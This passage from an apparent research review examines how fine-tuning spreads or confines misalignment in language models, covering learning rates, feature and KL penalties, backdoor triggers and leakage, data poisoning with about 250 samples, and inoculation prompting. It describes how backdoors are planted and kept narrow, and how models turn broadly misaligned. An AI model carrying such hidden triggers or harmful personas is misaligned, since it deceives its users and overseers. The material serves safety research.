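The low learning rate may have had this effect on GPT-4o. Its cumulative learning rate was 3% of a default run's, so the weights probably moved much less and the loss probably ended higher. Schreiber and Goldstein could not check this because they had no access to the training-loss curve. They also tried only one reduced rate. GPT-4o learned from code, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model learned from financial advice, which may not involve a skill that levels off so early.

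Schreiber and Goldstein suggest two ways a low learning rate could help. It may work like early stopping, by keeping the model from reaching the late phase of training in which misalignment appears. Or slower optimisation may let the model find a narrower solution. Only the second would contradict Zhang and colleagues, and testing it would require comparing the default and low-rate runs at the same loss.

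Low learning rates also protect ordinary abilities. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models for specialised subjects and found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general ability, with comparable performance in the target subject. They recommend trying a small learning rate first. Their own method, TALR, gave the best balance, but no method they tested removed the trade-off completely. Because this comparison also matches models by performance on the task, it doesn't show whether a low rate leads the model to a different solution or the model stops short of the same one.

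### Trajectory lock-in

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) proposes a general version of the "same curve" explanation. When task loss is plotted against broad ability throughout training, runs under fixed training conditions follow one shared curve, an effect the paper calls trajectory lock-in. Many stabilisers, meaning techniques intended to protect a model during fine-tuning, mainly change how fast the model moves along the curve rather than the curve itself. A developer who compares two techniques after the same number of steps may therefore credit one with protecting the model when it has only slowed training.

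The distance the weights have moved is a poor guide to the damage, because two runs can move them equally far and end with very different broad abilities. Similarly, in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment, a monitor based on the total change in the weights missed half of the dangerous checkpoints.

A run can leave the curve only if training moves the weights in different directions. The loss rises steeply when the weights move in some directions and gently in others. In runs that escaped lock-in, the updates had shifted towards the gentler directions, and the models kept more broad ability at the same training performance. The experiments covered several model sizes and types of data, but measured broad abilities, not misalignment. Zhang and colleagues' schedule results are what one would expect if misalignment followed a similar curve, but they are only one case.

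Misalignment may also be hard to separate from the task by changing only the schedule. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that models can learn a harmful task narrowly, but that the general solution, in which the model misbehaves everywhere, is more stable and more efficient. According to Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, the general solution requires a smaller change to the weights. If training only rewards a lower loss on bad advice, a different schedule still leads towards the general solution because it is easier to learn. Changing the objective could make the narrow solution easier.

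Changing the objective can also increase misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used a misaligned teacher model to train student models on harmless prompts. Some students were trained in the usual way on the teacher's written answers. Others were trained by distillation, which trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. Distillation transferred more misalignment, even when the students wrote all the answers themselves and the teacher only scored their tokens. Supplying the teacher's full probabilities had about the same effect as supplying only those scores, so the greater transfer doesn't seem to come simply from giving the student more information per token.

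### A penalty on chosen features

*BLOCK-EM*, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, changes the objective by penalising the internal features that seem to produce misalignment. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features for the activations after layer 20 of 32.

They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it was misaligned, and compared its activations with the original's on 44 test prompts. They kept the 250 features whose activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most. As Wang and colleagues had done, they then checked which features could misalign the original model when pushed one way and improve the misaligned copy when pushed the other way. Finally, they measured how much each of these features could change the model's behaviour before more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and chose the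 best 20.

During a fresh fine-tuning run, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same examples. Let $z_k$ be the activation of feature $k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^0$ its activation in the frozen copy. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\right],$$

where $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, $K^-$ those that fall, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average runs over the tokens of the training answers. A feature costs nothing if it stays put or moves in the safe direction, and the penalty leaves all the other features free.

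Without the penalty, a model trained for one epoch on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. The rate fell to 21% with $\lambda$ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with $\lambda$ at 100,000, though at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the 20 features found with financial data to protect models trained on six kinds of bad data. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93% on average, and the largest reductions in the sweep were about 95%. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models gave the intended bad advice 4% less often in relative terms. Penalising 20 random features had no effect on misalignment.

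With the penalty, misalignment was much lower and training loss ended only modestly higher than without it. None of the 29 schedules produced this kind of result. The Max Score Difference would still not have reflected it, because the loss was slightly higher. Changing the objective can therefore break the link between loss and misalignment, at least for one epoch.

#### The return of misalignment

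Misalignment gradually returned over further epochs on the same data, even with strong penalties. After two epochs at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 40% for an unprotected model after one epoch.

In the one-epoch runs, the learning rate started at $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and fell steadily to zero, while the longer runs used a constant rate of half that starting value. Both schedules give the same cumulative learning rate over the first epoch, and a second epoch at the constant rate doubles it. The difference in schedule might affect exactly when misalignment returned, but it can't easily explain why misalignment kept rising from one epoch to the next.

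This is the clearest evidence so far that more training on the same examples can spread a behaviour that stayed narrow in a shorter run. However, the training included a penalty, so the result doesn't show that the behaviour would also spread late in ordinary fine-tuning. More epochs also usually lower the training loss, so the spread could depend on a closer fit to the examples, the number of updates, or both.

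#### Three explanations for the return

Ustaomeroglu and Qu first considered whether features that once represented misalignment had come to represent something else, since the sparse autoencoder stayed fixed while the model changed. They found that the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations accurately throughout the longer run, and they cite earlier work in which features stayed stable through fine-tuning. However, accurate reconstruction is only weak evidence that the features kept their meaning, because an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well even if the later layers have started to use them differently.

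Misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the earlier ones. The penalty applies at layer 20 and does not directly constrain the later layers, so changes there could have bypassed it. Such changes are not necessary for misalignment to return, though they could contribute when the later layers are also trained.

They favour the explanation that the 20 features didn't cover every route to misalignment at layer 20, and that the earlier layers learned to use the other routes. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout the run, so the model had not reactivated the blocked features.

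They looked for the source of the misalignment by activation patching, which means replacing some of one model's activations with another's while it runs. They replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's for every token it generated. Misalignment dropped to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers still had their fine-tuned weights, so they evidently could not produce the misalignment alone. In a second experiment, they patched only the activations for the prompt, one layer at a time, and patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones.

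Patching shows where the misalignment comes from, but not which features carry it. It replaces the whole activation at layer 20, so it would work equally well if the original 20 features had changed their meaning. A new search for features in the model whose misalignment had returned gives more specific evidence. The 20 best new features scored an average of 14% for their power to cause and repair misalignment, compared with 24% for the original set. So other features at the same layer could control the behaviour, though less strongly.

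Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer runs with a larger set of 100 features from both the original search and the new one. Misalignment stayed lower at every penalty strength they compared. But they had already found that penalising more features generally reduces misalignment. A comparison with 100 features from the original search alone would show whether the new features mattered because they were the model's way around the penalty or because they made the set larger.

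Incomplete coverage is still the most plausible of the three explanations. It also fits the finding that the general solution is more efficient, since training that keeps pushing the loss down would tend to reach that solution by another route. If this explanation is right, a one-epoch test may be better evidence of how long a defence lasts than of whether it works.

### Penalties that keep the model near its starting point

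A developer can avoid choosing features by penalising any change in the model's output probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to token $v$, and $p_0(v)$ is the original model's, the loss at each position becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p_0(v)}.$$

The added term is zero if the two models agree exactly, and grows as they diverge.

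Kaczér and colleagues compared this penalty with several other defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. They trained two Qwen models for one epoch on insecure code or on harmful advice about law, medicine or security. The table averages their results over the four datasets, with one run for each combination of dataset and defence. Broad misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and narrow misalignment is the share for questions on the training subject.

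| Defence | Broad, 7B model | Narrow, 7B model | Broad, 32B model | Narrow, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Penalty on distance between activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | – | – |
| Steering towards "evil" during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| 5% extra ordinary examples, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
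| 5% extra ordinary examples, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

The KL penalty removed about 90% of the broad misalignment but also about half of the narrow behaviour. The medical results for the 7B model suggest that it did more than slow the learning, which is all that lock-in would predict. With no defence, narrow misalignment rose from 0.2% to 51.7% and broad misalignment from 0.1% to 19.8%. With the penalty, narrow misalignment reached 35.8% and broad misalignment 1.6%. If ordinary training follows a straight line between its start and end points on the bell-curve scale that Mukherjee and colleagues used, a model with a narrow rate of 35.8% should have a broad rate of about 12%. A line based on two points is weak evidence, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the penalty also reduced how far a given amount of narrow learning spread.

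The penalty on activation distance had almost no effect at any strength Kaczér and colleagues tried. It sums the squared changes in activations at every fifth layer, regardless of their direction. The direction of the change may again matter more than its amount, though a stronger penalty might have had more effect.

To steer a model, Kaczér and colleagues added a direction associated with evil behaviour to its activations during training, so that the weights did not have to move in that direction to fit the bad examples, and removed it afterwards. Inoculation prompting does something similar with an instruction. Steering gave the least spread in both models but also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. In a small reinforcement learning experiment on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with ordinary training but fell to 38% with strong steering.

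#### Adding ordinary examples

Mixing in ordinary examples preserved the narrow behaviour best. Kaczér and colleagues selected these examples by comparing two losses. For each one, they computed the loss of an aligned model, $L_{\text{aligned}}$, and the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, $L_{\text{mis}}$, and ranked the examples by

$$\frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

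where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. A high score means that the misaligned models find a good answer unusually hard to predict. A model that drifts towards a bad persona will therefore do badly on these examples, and its training loss will push it back. Many of the top examples were refusals, which tended to make the trained model's answers incoherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out.

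In *Selective Generalization*, however, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found that mixing a limited amount of alignment data into the training set was not enough to prevent misalignment. They compared seven methods of using such data. A simple KL penalty on the alignment data did better than more sophisticated methods, though all the methods traded capability against alignment. These results are partly consistent with those of Kaczér and colleagues, whose random examples also left some misalignment, especially in the 32B model. After medical training, 11% of that model's answers to general questions were still misaligned.

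#### Where the KL penalty applies

The two studies also applied the KL penalty to different text. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the fine-tuning examples, so it directly opposed the behaviour they wanted the model to learn. The penalty seriously hindered learning when the new task contradicted what the model already knew. They invented an algebra task in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. On the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but fine-tuning with the penalty reached only 0% to 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without.

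A penalty on other text avoids this conflict because it discourages changes only where the new behaviour doesn't belong. Anna Soligo and Ed Turner's research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models trained with a KL penalty on subjects other than medicine, which gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions. So a model can learn the narrow solution when the objective explicitly penalises changes elsewhere. The remaining risk, similar to the one in *BLOCK-EM*, is that the behaviour could still spread to kinds of prompt that the penalty doesn't cover.

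#### KL penalties over longer runs

A simple calculation suggests that a KL penalty could weaken with time. Take one token in a training answer, to which the original model gave a probability of 0.1%. If training raises this to $a$ and the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the loss for that token is

$$-\log a + \lambda\left[a\log\frac{a}{0.001} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{0.999}\right].$$

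With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Kaczér and colleagues chose, this is lowest when $a$ is about 97%. If the code averages the two terms in the same way, a model trained for long enough would therefore still learn to produce the token nearly every time. Yet after one epoch, their models showed the narrow behaviour only about half as often as undefended ones. The penalty may therefore have worked partly by slowing the learning, and the failures on the algebra task may have been partly due to too little training.

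It is unclear whether the default persona would hold up during the rest of that learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained every model for a single epoch, or about 340 steps on the harmful datasets. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained for one epoch when they compared their method with KL penalties of several strengths, and found that KL gave a worse balance between safety and performance. They ran the longer test only on their own penalty. No published experiment appears to follow a KL-penalised model through several epochs, so the two methods could rank differently in a longer run.

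According to Kaczér and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that once the penalty was removed, even a little further training was enough for the narrow misalignment to spread.

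## Behaviours taught behind a trigger or a special prompt

A developer can try to keep a behaviour narrow by tying it to a trigger, a cue in the prompt that switches it on. The trigger might be a rare word, a formatting instruction or a particular system prompt. A behaviour trained to appear only when its trigger is present is a backdoor. Attackers plant backdoors deliberately, but ordinary fine-tuning can create something similar by accident if all the examples of a behaviour share some feature.

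Longer training could change such a behaviour in two opposite ways. The model might get better at telling prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, which would make the behaviour narrower. Or the behaviour might get stronger until it also appears without the trigger, an effect known as leakage.

### A small model of leakage

A model with two adjustable numbers shows how either could happen. Let $p$ be the probability of the behaviour, and let $c$ be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Then write

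$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + wc,$$

where $b$ is the default tendency and $w$ is the effect of the trigger. Start with $b=-7$ and $w=0$, so that the behaviour appears in 0.09% of answers whatever the prompt.

If every training example contains the trigger, each training step raises $b$ and $w$ equally, because they contribute equally to every prediction. Half of what the model learns therefore goes into its default behaviour. Contrasting examples, which lack the trigger and show normal behaviour, lower $b$ without changing $w$. The table compares training with no contrasting examples to training with one per triggered example.

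| Behaviour with the trigger | Leakage, no contrasting examples | Leakage, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 3% |
| 93% | 10% | 7% |
| 99% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 49% | 0.15% |

Without contrast, leakage more than doubles between the last two rows, although performance on the trained task barely changes. With contrast, leakage peaks at about 7% and then falls, so early stopping could leave more leakage than a full run would.

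The even split between $b$ and $w$ is an assumption that strongly affects the outcome. If nine tenths of the change went into the trigger, leakage without contrast would be only 0.3% in the third row and 0.4% in the last.

### How much of the behaviour the cue absorbs

Some real models seem to show the behaviour almost only when the cue is present. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice with no benign examples. Every request ended with an instruction to answer between start and end tags, and every answer did so. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of test questions that included the instruction, but only 0.0% to 1.0% of those that didn't. So contrasting examples aren't always necessary to confine misalignment to the cue. The original model's safety training may already have suppressed misalignment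 when the cue was absent, or the formatting instruction may have been an unusually easy cue to learn.

Other prompts confine the trained behaviour much less. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Two of the behaviours, mentioning goblins and reasoning concisely, were harmless, and the others were sycophancy and reward hacking. Goblin mentions learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread to most other prompts, while those learned under some of the more unusual prompts remained confined to the training prompt.

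Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their state under the default prompt. The further a prompt moved them, the narrower the behaviour taught under it, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether the link was causal, they trained the model to respond to web text under a "playful" prompt as it would under the default prompt, then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt. Narrowness fell from 26 percentage points to 5.6. For goblin mentions, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so closeness to the default persona only partly explains narrowness.

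Earlier training also affects how far a behaviour spreads. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model one behaviour with no system prompt, a second behaviour taught under a special prompt spread more widely than it otherwise would have. Narrowness fell most, from 63.5 to 4.8, when both stages taught the model to mention goblins, but in that case the first stage had already made goblin mentions part of the default persona. Although the experiments did not vary the length of either stage, they suggest that the same number of steps under the same prompt can cause different amounts of spread, depending on what the model learned before.

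### More epochs and more examples

Very few studies measure leakage at successive points in training. Backdoor researchers usually train until the backdoor works and then stop. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, extended training separately for each backdoor until it was reliable, which took a few hundred steps. One of the triggers was an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The training data contained about as many triggered examples as near misses, which were prompts on related subjects with ordinary answers. The near misses taught the model the exact condition and not just the topic.

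*BackdoorVLM* (2025) comes closer to a test of duration. It covers models that take both images and text, and its main experiments mixed about 200 poisoned examples (examples that teach the backdoor) into 20,000 clean ones. One test ran for up to five epochs of roughly 160 steps each, with a batch size of 128. One trigger was a patch of visual noise in the image, and the other combined that patch with the invented word "BadMagic" in the text.

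After a single epoch, the combined trigger of a word and a patch worked nearly every time for almost all of the five target behaviours. But the word alone worked just as well, and the patch alone did almost nothing. Four more epochs did not teach the model to respond only when both were present, because no training example showed the word without the patch. Training for too many epochs also made the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

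The experimenters then added examples that paired only one half of a combined trigger with a normal answer. The table shows how often two combined triggers made the models refuse to answer, before and after this change. The optimised trigger used a text string and an image patch that the experimenters had tuned by computer.

| Model | Trigger | Text half alone, before | Text half alone, after | Both halves, before | Both halves, after |
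|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Word and noise patch | 100% | 79.1% | 100% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Optimised | 100% | 9.3% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Word and noise patch | 99.8% | 9.8% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Optimised | 100% | 5.8% | 100% | 98.4% |

In three of the four cases, adding contrasting examples made the behaviour narrower, which extra epochs had not done. The exception was the first case, where LLaVA apparently couldn't detect the noise patch well enough to use it, so the new examples made the backdoor less reliable but no narrower.

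More poisoned examples can help a model learn a difficult cue. Another *BackdoorVLM* backdoor made the model call a car a banana, with the noise patch as the trigger. When poisoned examples were about 1% of the data, LLaVA made this mistake in 17.1% of cases with the patch and 11.2% without it. At about 5%, it did so in 71.7% of cases with the patch and 0.1% without it. The original model never made the mistake, so the 11.2% was leakage, and it nearly disappeared as the model learned the cue. The training data also included ordinary pictures of cars with correct answers, so the fall in leakage matches the small model's prediction for training with contrast. The two runs had almost the same number of steps, so the difference came from the examples rather than the length of training.

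#### The number of poisoned examples

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

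The same held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a three-word trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. In a one-epoch run, 100 times as much data means about 100 times as many steps, so the total length of the run mattered much less than the number of steps that taught the backdoor. The model also continued to refuse harmful requests without the trigger or with a similar but incorrect one. The training data had taught this contrast directly, since it matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal.

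The attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but also on how they are batched. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so putting many poisoned examples in one batch wastes some of them. Most of these runs used each poisoned example only once, so they don't show whether 50 examples repeated five times would work as well as 250 different ones.

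One of their experiments tracked how leakage changed with exposure. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia on up to 10 batches made up entirely of poisoned text, which switched from English to German after the trigger. The attack was already strong after four batches. The model never switched language without a trigger, but as the number of poisoned batches rose, it switched somewhat more often after phrases that resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly corrected this. The behaviour, which was harmless, may have spread no further because each poisoned document contained English text before the trigger, which gave the model examples of staying in English when the trigger was absent.

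Even with a well-chosen trigger, a model can show the behaviour when the trigger is absent. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that, before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B trained with the cleanest class of trigger phrases showed the behaviour in 94% to 95% of prompts with the trigger and 0% to 18% of prompts without it.

### Conditional misalignment in mixed data

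Developers mix ordinary examples into the training data to stop bad behaviour from spreading. But these examples also contrast with the bad ones, so they can turn broad misalignment into conditional misalignment, which appears only in response to cues from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with two kinds of mixture.

The training data came from a set of 6,000 recipes, half for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and half for safe dishes without fish. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were fine-tuned on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. The test questions came in pairs, one ordinary and one with a link to fish or the sea. After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. It gave them 4.3% of the time when asked about making a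 quick buck in the maritime industry, but never when asked about making a quick buck in general. Its truthfulness on ordinary questions did not change.

In the second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless chat. They tested the models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, with and without a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, coding prompt |
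|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In the original experiment, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions. In this experiment, mixing one part chat with nine parts insecure code was enough to make the model give almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. The chat examples resemble the test questions far more than the code does, so they affect the model's behaviour on the very prompts used in that test.

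When given the coding prompt, the models are broadly misaligned, giving harmful advice and endorsing extreme views as well as writing bad code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss partly by shifting the model's general tendencies and partly by teaching tendencies tied to particular contexts. Mixing in benign data removes most of the general shift but leaves much of the context-specific behaviour. A developer who knows nothing about the bad examples would have trouble guessing which cues to test.

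These mixing runs all lasted one epoch, so they do not test duration. They do vary the share of bad data, and the results suggest that more exposure does not always have the same effect. The average rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. For example, when asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o was not most misaligned at the highest share of insecure code. To check this pattern, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares and found that the peaks and troughs differed by more than chance would explain.

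They also revisited the control in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on that data again looked aligned on the standard questions. When the questions included educational wording similar to that in the training data, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The benign explanation had kept misalignment out of the default persona without removing it entirely. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

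### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting creates a conditional behaviour on purpose, by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training but not in use.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed with two harmless traits that a system prompt requesting a trait during training can keep it out of the model's default behaviour. Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to a set of school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model carried both habits into ordinary conversation. When they instead trained it with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and then removed the prompt, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

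Their explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The small model of leakage shows the size of the effect. Suppose the prompt already produces Spanish 95% of the time before training, so that $b=-7$ and $w=10$. Training on these examples alone until the rate reaches 99% then raises leakage to only 0.2%, compared with 23% for a cue that had no effect before training. Leakage is still 0.6% when the rate reaches 99.9%.

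Tan and colleagues also followed the two traits through training by repeating the Spanish experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tracking the probabilities of 10 prepared answers under a neutral prompt. This is one of the few experiments to measure leakage of a harmless trait over time. English answers in capitals soon became highly probable. The probability of Spanish answers in normal type rose at first but levelled off early. Further training did not overcome the inoculation, at least within that run and for one-word answers.

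The technique also worked on emergent misalignment. A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviours and showed them without the prompt. Instructions that did not mention the unwanted behaviour did not work, even if they otherwise resembled ones that did.

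#### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues tested how well inoculation confines a behaviour. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. With no system prompt, misalignment was low, but it returned under benign prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor models trained on secure code reacted this way. Across all the system prompts they tested, including the inoculation prompt, the misalignment rate reached 31%.

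A second dataset contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, hidden among about 3,000 benign examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the formatting of those 90 examples. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated the model with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This almost eliminated the answer in most runs when there was no system prompt, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Prompts that shared only a few words with the original could also bring the answer back, as could one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

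The inoculated insecure-code models were trained for three epochs and the Hitler models for seven, while the mixing runs lasted one. These results do not establish whether the longer training made the triggers stronger, because the datasets, prompts and tests also differed and no experiment in the study varied only the number of epochs.

Some of the study's results suggest that the amount of learning matters. Dubiński and colleagues had models produce deliberately wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Under the same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. In further tests on two open models, conditional misalignment rose with the model's loss on the training answers. Less familiar answers leave the model more to learn, and some of what it learns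 evidently becomes conditional on the prompt.

### The prompt as an accidental trigger

*Inoculation Prompting* attributes the effect to the behaviour requested in the prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* suggests that part of the effect occurs because any fixed text that appears in every training example can become a trigger, whatever the text means. If developers then remove the text, everything the model learned may weaken, including the behaviour they wanted to keep.

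The post tests this with irrelevant prompts, such as the fact that Venus spins clockwise. In several of its seven set-ups, these prompts also suppressed some traits, occasionally as much as a real inoculation prompt did. In one set-up, a Qwen model learned to speak French and be playful, and a fixed prompt asking for playfulness suppressed both traits. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French but increased playfulness only slightly. With insecure code, however, rephrasing eliminated the benefit of inoculation. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, a fixed inoculation prompt again suppressed both traits, but irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more, contrary to the objection.

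If an inoculation prompt asks for exactly what the training data contains, the loss is already low and the model learns very little of anything. This can look like successful inoculation when it is closer to not training at all. By contrast, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the prompts in its misalignment experiments often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour before training, possibly because the original model refused. Such a prompt is initially no better than an irrelevant one at producing the behaviour, so any suppression would have to come from a link between the prompt and the behaviour that the model learns during training.

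The post also varied the size of the training dataset, the closest it came to varying duration. With trait pairs such as French and playfulness, a mismatch between training and test prompts suppressed the traits more as the dataset grew. The model may have been learning to rely more on the prompt as a cue. But suppression is measured relative to a model trained and tested without the mismatch, and that model may have learned the traits better from more data. The Spanish and capitals experiment showed no clear trend with dataset size. Each result came from one random seed, so a weak trend would be hard to detect.

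The objection limits the claims for inoculation but doesn't overturn them. The post itself concludes that inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the unwanted trait. Fixed wording adds a second, cruder effect, and comparing only prompted with unprompted training can't separate the two effects.

### Clean examples under varied prompts

Standard inoculation puts the same prompt on every training example, so the data never shows how the model should behave without it. To address this, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stratified version that uses a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. These examples get a mix of neutral prompts, irrelevant prompts and prompts that forbid the unwanted behaviour. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

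In an earlier post under the same title, Dymkiewicz and colleagues report that each run had 5,000 training positions. The clean set contained only 250 distinct examples, 5% of the total, but repetition raised its share to 25%. The amount of training stayed fixed, so each repeated clean example replaced a contaminated one.

Across six pairs of traits, including French with capital letters and historical context with dangerous sports advice, the stratified version leaked less than standard inoculation and kept more of the wanted behaviour. It also produced less emergent misalignment in all three set-ups with harmful advice. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, on sports advice, it leaked less and kept more of the wanted trait than standard inoculation, rephrased inoculation or inoculation adapters. However, the stratified version does not remove the backdoor, because the inoculation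 prompt still brings out the unwanted behaviour. Average leakage under other prompts also remained higher than in a model trained entirely on clean data.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues separated the effect of repeating clean examples from the effect of their prompts. Repetition reduced leakage even when the examples kept the inoculation prompt, but giving them varied prompts reduced it more. Repeating 250 clean examples to fill a quarter of the training positions reduced leakage about as much as using 1,250 or 2,500 distinct clean examples without repetition. Filling more than a quarter brought no consistent improvement.

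Leakage rose substantially when contaminated examples were mistakenly sorted into the clean group, because the model then saw the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts. Clean examples mistakenly given the inoculation prompt did little harm. They weakened the trigger roughly in proportion to their number, so replacing half of the contaminated answers under that prompt with clean ones cut the unwanted behaviour there by about half. In this mixed case, more training would probably not push the behaviour towards 100%, since only half of the training answers under the prompt show it.

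These experiments varied how often the model saw each kind of example within a run of fixed length, but did not track how leakage changed during the run. In one comparison, Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained only on the small clean set, repeating it about 20 times to match the length of the other runs. This repetition preserved more of the wanted behaviour than a single pass did, but in some set-ups it made many of the model's answers too poor to score.

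## What further training removes, hides or brings back

Developers often train a model on other data after it has learned a narrow behaviour, and the length of this further training also affects the default persona. Further training can remove a behaviour that has spread, leave it showing only under certain prompts, or strengthen one that had been too rare to notice.

### Realignment within a few hundred examples

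Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice, in batches of four. After 35 steps, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with the secure code and 0.5% with the health advice. Thirty-five batches of four contain 140 examples, though the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Even 200 is only about 3% of the number of examples used to misalign the model.

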